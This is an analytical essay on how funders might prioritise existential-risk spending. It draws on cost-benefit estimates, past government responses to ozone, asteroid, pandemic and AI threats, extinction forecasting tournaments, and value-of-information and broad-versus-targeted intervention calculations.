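The weakest figure is the estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. To break even, the package must reduce risk by about 0.06 points. That is about a thirtieth of the total risk if the total is 1.85 per cent per decade, but nearly a third if it is 0.2 per cent.

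The total is also a poor guide to the value of the separate parts. Biosecurity accounts for about 94 per cent of the itemised cost, while the nuclear and AI measures together cost at most about $20 billion. Some of the biosecurity spending could be poor value even if the whole package passes. However, that spending has independent support from an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost.

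On the cautious figures, the American government should be willing to pay up to about $65 billion per basis point. That is far above the price of about $4 billion at which a project breaks even with global health charities, because agencies value an American life at $7 million or more, whereas a good charity can save a life for about $5,000. A project far too expensive for a donor may therefore still be a sensible use of public money.

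If governments followed this analysis, donors would have less reason to fund vaccines or disease monitoring. They could instead fund what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges that would help civilisation recover. Refuges do little for people alive today, so a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would build them only if its citizens were willing to pay for them. But governments may not follow the analysis. American agencies have long used cost-benefit analysis to write regulations, yet the United States still spends far less on guarding against catastrophes than such analysis would justify.

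### Ozone, asteroids and pandemics

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. American regulators banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and later led to an almost complete ban. Politicians could offer voters a personal benefit, because protecting the ozone layer prevents skin cancer. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

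The asteroid threat had no such opponents, but governments took longer to respond. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Little happened until 1994, when astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998, under pressure from Congress, NASA undertook to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It reached that target a few years late. In 2005 Congress set a similar target for asteroids at least 140 metres across, to be met by 2020, but provided too little money. NASA had found fewer than half of them by the deadline.

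Political attention to pandemics has risen and fallen. In 2005, as bird flu spread in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic and got most of it. The government used up much of its mask stockpile in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and had not fully replenished it when hospitals ran short of masks in 2020.

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress approved over $4 trillion in relief. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics and other biological threats, or about two cents for each dollar of relief. Congress did not approve the plan. In 2025 the health department cancelled almost $500 million in projects on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna designed within days in 2020. Even a warning event this large did not lead to lasting preparation, as Healy and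 Malhotra's results would suggest.

### AI in 2025 and 2026

American policy on AI changed direction much faster. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump cancelled a Biden order that required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. His administration then took a hands-off approach (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*).

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and security on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed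 officials to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. It did not authorise officials to require licences for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or a second model, Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew both models from public use. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026)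 reports that the government soon relaxed the controls and that Fable was back by 1 July.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the government cleared a wider launch in July. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions in June. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so companies and donors had to guess at the rules. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) examined the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions*.

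The White House continued to prefer agreements to laws. Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*) reports that the vice president praised this approach on 29 September, when the administration announced another executive order and a deal with AI companies. Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December, AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

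Congress acted more slowly. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation. Public alarm did bring some members of the two parties together. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their joint bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

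*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
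| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling about every four months, close to its recent pace, AI will be able to complete tasks more than twenty times as long by the time most of the measures start.

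The administration's statements in 2025 made official action seem very unlikely. A donor who relied on them might have funded a private scheme to test models before release, which the government's own tests would now partly duplicate. If the donor had instead funded training for independent auditors, betting that someone would eventually require audits, those auditors would now be in demand.

### Why some responses were faster than others

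Officials can act quickly when they don't have to wait for a new law or budget. Regulators used existing powers to ban CFC sprays, and the Commerce Department needed only a letter signed by its secretary to restrict Anthropic's models. Officials can also reverse such decisions quickly, as they did with the restrictions on Fable, which lasted less than three weeks.

Many of the responses followed a vivid event. The ozone hole, the impacts on Jupiter, the spread of bird flu and the hacking abilities of Mythos all gave politicians something definite to react to. But regulators banned CFC sprays seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole, so such an event is not always necessary. Cost and opposition don't explain the differences well either. Searching for asteroids was cheap and uncontroversial, yet it took 18 years from the first warning to get a firm commitment. AI companies are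 rich and well connected, but the industry's objections in May only delayed the order by 12 days and narrowed it.

Whether a response lasts may depend on how much money it needs each year. The ban on CFCs needed no large yearly budget once companies had switched to other chemicals. But masks expire, vaccine factories need orders, and telescopes need staff, so a later Congress can end these protections simply by losing interest. If this explanation is right, donors should expect governments to neglect protection that needs yearly funding, even after a strong initial response.

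Four cases are too few to test these explanations. The threats differed in how visible they were, who stood to lose from regulation, how much protection cost and which officials had the power to act. Any of these differences could explain the outcomes.

### Forecasting from four cases

A funder who wants a number could use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples:

Estimated chance of action = (cases in which governments acted + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2)

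If any official action counts, governments acted in all four cases and the estimate is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 per cent. If only lasting action that dealt with most of the danger counts, ozone is the one clear success and the estimate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33 per cent. These estimates are close to the 80 and 30 per cent in the example of masks and laboratory rules, so the choice of definition is enough to reverse the ranking.

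Counting the search for large asteroids as a second success makes two successes in four, an estimate of 50 per cent. If every probability seemed equally likely beforehand, the 90 per cent range is 19 to 81 per cent. Even with 20 successes in 40, the range would be about 37 to 63 per cent.

The sample is also biased, because threats that governments responded to are easier to remember than threats they ignored. This makes politicians look more responsive than they are. The examples come mainly from the United States, and other governments may behave differently. None of these threats has yet come close to causing extinction, so they are weak evidence of how politicians would behave if they believed extinction was imminent.

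A funder can still improve on a single guess by asking what the government would have to do for each project. A private stock of masks becomes redundant only if the government builds its own and keeps replacing it, so the relevant estimate is 33 per cent and the masks keep about two-thirds of their value. A standard for safety auditors might need only an official request to companies, so the estimate of 83 per cent is closer and the standard keeps about five-sixths of its value. Both projects may then be worth funding, although a single estimate of how responsive politicians are would have made one look better than the other.

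## The quality of information about risks

Officials can respond to a danger only if somebody has noticed it and told them. A funder also needs to know how large the danger is compared with others. Society can be good at detecting dangers and bad at estimating their size, or the reverse. For example, astronomers could track every large asteroid while funders still overestimated the threat from asteroids, and a funder could estimate pandemic risk accurately in a world where nobody noticed outbreaks until they had spread. Poor detection makes the world more dangerous and lowers the value of any project that needs a warning, while poor estimates send money to the wrong projects but leave the danger as it is.

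### Seeing a danger in time

Asteroids are the easiest danger to detect because they follow predictable orbits. Once astronomers have found one, they can usually work out decades ahead whether it will hit Earth. Survey results also accumulate, because an asteroid that astronomers rule out stays ruled out for a long time.

Nobody can list the viruses that will cause future pandemics, so detection means noticing an outbreak while it is small. If an outbreak starts with one person and infections double every four days, there are about 130 infections after 28 days and about 1,000 after 40. Health workers who notice the outbreak 12 days sooner have an eighth as many people to trace and isolate, which may decide whether containment works. Earlier detection would give a vaccine programme only 12 extra days. If a virus spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill, or an attacker releases it in several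 cities, containment may be impossible by the time hospitals notice.

When a technology is new, there may be no danger to observe yet. Companies had sold CFCs for more than 40 years before two chemists worked out that they threatened the ozone layer. An engineered virus or a dangerous AI system doesn't exist until somebody builds it, and then its builders may be the only people who know it exists. Convergence Analysis lists the value of "horizon-scanning", the systematic search for unnoticed dangers, as an open question. It also asks how often people overestimate or underestimate the risks of new technology.

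Most improvements in detection equipment help with only one risk. Better telescopes, for example, won't reveal a virus. But detecting many different risks depends on whether people report what they find, especially when it embarrasses them.

### Concealment and near misses

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism within days, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. The first cases of SARS, an often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese authorities did not inform the World Health Organization until February 2003. In 2005 the organisation's members agreed to report possible international emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them, but the organisation still cannot punish a government that fails to report.

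Laboratories have similar reasons for secrecy. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. Concealment like this also distorts later estimates. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that forecasters could not agree on whether to count suspected laboratory escapes as well as confirmed ones.

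Even a complete historical record tells us little about how likely the worst dangers are. No nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022. Under the statistical rule of three, if something hasn't happened in n years, its yearly probability is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit for such a war is therefore 3.9 per cent a year, which would still allow a 95 per cent chance of one by 2100.

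Near misses provide more data than catastrophes because they are more common. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If ten such incidents in 77 years each had a one in 20 chance of ending in nuclear war, the risk was about 0.65 per cent a year. It would be twice as high if governments had kept another ten secret, and a tenth as high if each incident had only a one in 200 chance. Some forecasters tried this method, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, but they had to guess both how many near misses there had been and how dangerous each one was.

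Incident reporting can improve both guesses, because a good report describes which safeguards failed and which one held. But people must feel safe enough to report. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot penalise them. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

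The number of reported near misses is a poor measure of danger. Suppose laboratories have 100 near misses a year and report 10 per cent of them. If near misses fall to 50 and laboratories start reporting 30 per cent, reports rise from 10 to 15 although the danger has halved. A funder who took the increase as a sign of greater danger would be wrong, and a regulator who punished the laboratories for it would soon get fewer reports.

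### What 169 forecasters thought

Funders have to rely on judgement where there is little to count. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgements from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which Clancy took his estimates of extinction risk. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, mostly on questions about politics and economics that were resolved within a year or two. The experts included about 30 specialists in AI, 14 in biological risks and 13 in nuclear weapons.

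The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams thought. The organisers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. These are the median estimates for extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
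| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| All causes (all experts) | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The two groups were closer on catastrophes, which the organisers defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave a 20 per cent chance of one by 2100 and superforecasters 9 per cent. For a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons, the figures were 8 and 4 per cent. The groups differed twofold on nuclear catastrophe but sevenfold on nuclear extinction, which suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Research on nuclear winter might therefore settle more of the dispute than further study of how wars start.

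The ratio of the specialists' estimates to the superforecasters' ranges from 1 to 100, depending on the risk. This variation matters to a funder choosing among existential risks, who could ignore the disagreement if the specialists' estimates were six times as high for every risk. If a given sum cuts each risk by the same fraction, nuclear work does about seven times as much good as work on engineered pathogens on the superforecasters' figures. Pathogen work does nearly twice as much good as nuclear work if the specialists' figures are used instead.

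I would not put much weight on that reversal.

Only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey, and the organisers kept the question out of the team discussions in case written arguments helped an attacker. People who think a danger is serious are also more likely to specialise in it, and the nuclear specialists' estimate was about three times that of experts from other fields. When Williams treats all the experts as one group, they rank pathogens below nuclear weapons, as the superforecasters did.

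The two groups' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of eight, but both ranked AI first among the risks. Rose Hadshar, who analysed the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers.

### Four months of argument

The organisers paid prizes for persuasive arguments, and teammates voted on whose comments had helped most. Few people changed their minds. The AI specialists' median for extinction from AI fell from 6 to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap in percentage points about halved, but the specialists' median was still about eight times as high. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, doubts that debate caused all of this change. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters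 and experts think about existential risks*, he said that news about AI during the tournament may have contributed.

The format may partly explain why the two sides didn't come to agree. Participants who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled hasty notes, slow replies and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. But the two sides also hardly changed their views in a later project that gave them much more time. Some of its 22 participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 per cent, and the others put it at about 0.1 per cent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds, but the answer to the best one would have closed only about one point of the 25-point gap on average.

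The worried group and the sceptics both gave about a 90 per cent chance of powerful AI by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger will come, which matters more for deciding how urgently to spend than whether AI safety is a real problem.

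### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple method that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than an individual's forecasts.

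Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both cases, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon removal.

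The people with the best short-run forecasting records disagreed about extinction. The correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk was close to zero for every danger.

Forecasters may still be underestimating AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that its panel's forecasts mostly fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In spring 2026, the median expert on the same panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

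Superforecasters' and experts' views of AI seem to have converged more because of AI's rapid progress than because of argument. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. But the scale measures AI's impact, and people who agree about that can still disagree about the danger.

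### Forecasts that nobody can check

Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Survival would also be weak evidence about how high the risk had been. Suppose a funder thinks the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are equally likely to be the true risk of extinction from AI by 2100. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the probability the funder gives the specialists' figure should fall only from 50 to 49.3 per cent.

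The lack of feedback may also affect how people reason. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as they became less likely to be embarrassed by a check on their forecasts. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

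Small probabilities are also hard to express. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since they were more used to probabilities or already had views. A commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates a lot.

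Researchers have tried three ways to get around the problem. One, used in the tournament, was to reward people for predicting what others would forecast. In some earlier research, people who were good at this also tended to make more accurate short-run forecasts. The tournament participants who did it best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI specialists, the top fifth put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the whole group. But that top fifth was only five people, and superforecasters may have scored well partly because they know one another.

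Another approach is to score people's forecasts of nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. These would show who understands AI progress, but the earlier tournament's results give little reason to expect those people to be right about extinction too.

Conditional forecasts may be more useful to a funder. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalists about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A funder can decide which estimate to use by checking whether AI has matched the virologists on that test, even though nobody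 can check the 1.5 per cent directly.

AI may soon make such forecasts easier to produce. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in mid-2026 that the best AI forecasters were about six months from matching the best human ones. AI forecasters could answer thousands of conditional questions, but they have had no more feedback on forecasts about extinction than humans have.

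### When everyone makes the same mistake

About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who read the same books and talk to one another may share errors, and averaging their answers doesn't remove a shared error. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then:

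Variance of the average error = variance of one person's error × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With 80 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the average forecast is about as reliable as the average of three independent forecasters. Recruiting another thousand from the same circles would barely improve it.

Karger has some answers to this objection. The specialists agreed with the superforecasters about asteroids and similar dangers, so they don't exaggerate every risk. Their estimates also resemble those in earlier surveys of experts, although that is weak support if the surveys drew on the same community. And the selection of participants could have biased the results in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, while three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong. Karger therefore warns against assuming that the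 truth lies between the two groups' estimates.

Some of the error shared by estimates of existential risks probably cancels when a funder compares those risks with each other. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, perhaps because they see the world as fragile. Such an outlook would distort a comparison between these risks and malaria nets more than it would distort the ranking of the three risks.

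### What it is worth to find out

A funder who is unsure about a common assumption can pay for research on it. The most that research could be worth is the expected gain from learning the answer before choosing:

Value of information = average result of choosing after learning − result of the best choice without learning

Suppose two existential risk projects depend on one unknown, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The figures are invented units of good per dollar:

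| Option | Favourable | Unfavourable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Project B | 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Outside cause | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A funder restricted to A and B should choose A whatever the answer is, so learning it is worth nothing. A funder who can also support the outside cause would still choose A without knowing the answer, for an average of 6 units per dollar. Learning the answer raises the average to (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5, because the funder can then choose A in the favourable case and the outside cause in the unfavourable one. The information is therefore worth 1.5 units per dollar, and the funder could spend up to a fifth of the budget on it without ending up worse off.

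Research is rarely certain. If a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, A is worth 8.4 after good news and 3.6 after bad news. The funder switches away from A after bad news, so the average result is 6.7 and the study is worth 0.7. If the study is right only 60 per cent of the time, A is still worth 5.2 after bad news. The funder would choose A anyway, so the study is worth nothing. The study has value here only if it is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

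In *Value of GCR Information*, Anthony Barrett (2017) applies this reasoning to global catastrophic risks, using asteroids as the example. He measures the gain by how cost-effectively money reduces risk, which avoids putting a dollar value on human lives. He, too, finds that imperfect information could have significant value.

The tournament's figures give a more realistic case. Suppose $100 million would cut the extinction risk from either AI or nuclear weapons by a thousandth. On the specialists' estimates, AI work then costs about $330 million per basis point of risk removed and nuclear work $1.8 billion. On the superforecasters' estimates, the costs are $2.6 billion and $13.5 billion. Nuclear work costs more than five times as much on either set of estimates, so a funder choosing between these two has no reason to pay to find out which group is right. The disagreement does matter to a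 funder who would switch to malaria nets if reducing risk cost more than $670 million per basis point, the price implied by Duffy's threshold. That funder would choose AI work on the specialists' estimates and nets on the superforecasters'. Karger recommends that anyone using the forecasts try both groups' numbers and worry about the disagreement only if the decision changes.

Information that affects only one project can be valuable even if a funder has no options outside existential risk. If A is worth 10 or 2 but B is always worth 4.8, learning A's value before choosing is worth 1.4. A foundation that funds only existential risk should therefore spend its research money mainly on questions that affect its projects differently, such as whether a particular treaty is likely to pass. A foundation that also funds global health has more reason to study the assumptions its existential risk projects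 share.

### Spreading money across risks

Funders often divide their money among several dangers so that one mistake won't ruin all their work. This doesn't protect them against a mistake that all the projects share. If a funder splits its money equally between A and B, each dollar does 9 units of good in the favourable case and 1.8 in the unfavourable one. If it gives everything to A, each dollar does 10 or 2 units, which is better in both cases.

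If A and B depended on separate unknowns, the chance that both turned out badly would fall from one in two to one in four. Most real projects lie between these cases, and the formula for forecasters' errors applies to them too. If ten equally risky projects have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of an equal split among them is about 74 per cent of a single project's. If the projects were independent, the figure would be only 32 per cent. With a hundred projects and the same correlation of 0.5, it is still 71 per cent.

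A funder may have other good reasons to spread money, such as diminishing returns or doubts about a particular organisation. To protect against a shared mistake, however, the funder has to support something that does well when the assumption is false. Splitting the money equally between A and the outside cause gives 7.5 or 3.5, which raises the worst result from 2 to 3.5 but lowers the average from 6 to 5.5. A funder who cares only about averages should therefore not split the money.

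Some work on existential risk offers part of this protection. Suppose the shared assumption is that humanity has a long and safe future ahead. If that is wrong, a refuge that would matter only after a collapse loses most of its value, but a disease-monitoring network that also catches ordinary outbreaks still saves lives.

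## Working on a shared driver or on a single risk

A funder who fears that governments won't cooperate, or that nobody will notice the next danger in time, can fund work to change that condition as well as hedge against it. Work on a condition that affects many risks is called broad, and work on a single risk, such as asteroid impacts, is called targeted. To choose between them, a funder needs a measure that applies equally well to conditions and catastrophes.

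### How much a factor adds to total risk

Toby Ord's measure is the effect on total existential risk. In his 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he imagined pressing a button that removes a risk factor for the next century, and asked how far the total would fall:

Contribution of a factor = total risk as things stand − total risk without the factor

Ord's estimate that great power war adds more than one percentage point of existential risk comes from a guess that ruling out such a war would remove about a tenth of the total. Because the same measure applies to factors and to individual risks, a funder can compare the two directly. Ord thought effective altruists often missed this, seeing someone who worked on asteroids as an ally but not someone trying to reduce tension between China and America. For a security factor, which lowers risk, the measure is how much risk would fall if the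 factor were strengthened rather than removed. Ord suggested that better education might be one.

These contributions don't have to add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe will happen only if two governments are hostile and a certain weapon exists. Removing either the hostility or the weapon prevents it, so each accounts for all of the risk.

The estimates also go out of date. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Ord wrote that the situation was much worse than anyone had expected when he was writing *The Precipice*, so his figure of a tenth may now be too low.

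Ord treats climate change mainly as a risk factor, and guesses that as one it adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to existential risk. Dealing with it takes money, attention and goodwill that governments could use against other dangers. Some people worry more about double catastrophes, such as extreme warming followed by a pandemic, but Ord found it hard to construct a case where these add much risk. Suppose extreme warming has a one in 20 chance of happening and would multiply the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic by ten. Ord puts that risk at one in 10,000 this century, so the combination adds only 0.0045 percentage points. Now suppose ordinary warming strains governments enough to raise the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth. Ord puts that risk at one in 30, so this adds 0.33 points, more than 70 times as much. A factor therefore matters mostly through its effect on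 the largest risks. Ord admitted that few people had tried to make a stronger case for double catastrophes, and that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were more worried about climate change than he was.

*A Critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord offers several ways to judge a risk's importance without explaining how to combine them. One person might put AI first because it has the highest probability and may give no warning. Another might choose nuclear war because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity more exposed to other dangers. The button settles part of this dispute by putting nuclear war's indirect effects on the same scale as the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it leaves open how much weight to give a danger that may arrive sooner.

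### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), explain how one condition can make many risks worse. A danger has to get past three layers of defence before it causes extinction:

Probability of extinction = c × g × e

- c is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins
- g is the chance that the response then fails and the catastrophe becomes global
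- e is the chance that resilience then fails, so that nobody survives or the survivors never recover

Suppose these chances are 20, 50 and 10 per cent for an engineered virus (the numbers are invented). The probability of extinction is then 1 per cent, and halving any of the three chances reduces it to 0.5 per cent. The effect of a cut in percentage points depends on which chance is cut. Taking five points off the last halves the risk, while taking five points off the second reduces it only to 0.9 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three a funder can halve the most times.

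If a danger is almost certain to get past a layer of defence, halving that chance may be very hard. A large asteroid impact becomes a global catastrophe almost at once, so money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand or to feeding survivors afterwards. When each layer has a decent chance of stopping a danger, a large budget should cover all three layers, because the first money spent on each usually achieves the most. A small budget may run out before it is worth moving on from the best layer.

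Distrust between governments can weaken every layer. It can stop governments from agreeing on laboratory inspections, sharing news of an outbreak, or sending food to survivors. If it makes each layer 50 per cent more likely to fail, the chances in the example become 30, 75 and 15 per cent, and the probability of extinction rises from 1 to 3.4 per cent. A funder who looked only at laboratory inspections would count the increase in the first layer and miss most of the added risk. By the same arithmetic, a condition that makes each layer 10 per cent less likely to fail reduces the risk by 27 per cent.

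Other conditions mainly weaken one layer. As countries specialise and depend more on one another, a global disaster may become harder to survive. A first catastrophe can also disable the defences against a second. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the small-scale example of the 1977 collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife, and the congestion kept them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

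Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next dollar would do the most good if spent on a specific risk, a cluster of similar risks, or an underlying factor.

### A bad state that raises two risks

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the world enters a bad state, such as a long and hostile rivalry between great powers. In that state, each of two existential risks has a probability of 40 per cent. Otherwise each has a probability of 2.5 per cent. Within either state the two are independent, so:

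Total risk = 0.2 × (1 − 0.6²) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.975²) = 12.8% + 3.95% = 16.75%

Removing one risk entirely leaves the other, which has an average probability of 10 per cent, so the total risk falls by 6.75 percentage points. Removing the bad state leaves a total risk of about 4.9 per cent, a fall of 11.8 points. The two reductions add up to more than the total risk because they overlap. Once the bad state is gone, removing one of the risks lowers the total by only about 2.4 points more.

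No donor can remove either completely, but partial progress brings a proportional gain. Cutting the bad state's probability by a hundredth, from 20 to 19.8 per cent, gains 0.118 points, while cutting one of the risks by a hundredth gains 0.0675. Targeted work is therefore more cost-effective if a given sum would cut the single risk by more than 1.75 times the percentage by which it would cut the bad state's probability. In cost terms, a given percentage cut in the single risk has to be at least 43 per cent cheaper than the same percentage cut in the bad state's probability.

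That threshold rises with the number of risks that the bad state affects:

| Number of risks | Total risk | Gain from removing one risk | Gain from removing the bad state | How many times easier the single risk must be to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points | 7.5 points | 0.75 |
| 2 | 16.75% | 6.75 points | 11.8 points | 1.75 |
| 5 | 28% | 2.8 points | 16.1 points | 5.6 |
| 10 | 38% | 1.7 points | 15.4 points | 9.2 |

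If conflict between great powers is at least ten times as hard to reduce as a specific risk, as 80,000 Hours guesses, targeted work is more cost-effective in every row. If conflict is only five times as hard to reduce, broad work is more cost-effective when there are five or more risks. The comparison depends just as much on how far the bad state raises each risk. If it raised each of two risks to 10 per cent instead of 40, targeted work would be more cost-effective even if conflict and a specific risk were equally hard to reduce.

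The example also assumes that the bad state causes the higher risks. Two countries might instead be hostile because both are racing to build a dangerous technology. A donor who improved their relations without slowing the race would leave most of the danger in place.

### Improving what other people's money achieves

Some shared drivers change how much spending on risk reduction achieves without changing the danger. Suppose other funders spend $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, and a donor finds a way to make all of that work 1 per cent more effective, perhaps through faster clinical trials or better forecasts. The improvement does as much good as another $10 million a year spent at the average cost-effectiveness of that work. If the other funders spend only $10 million a year, the same improvement is worth $100,000 a year.

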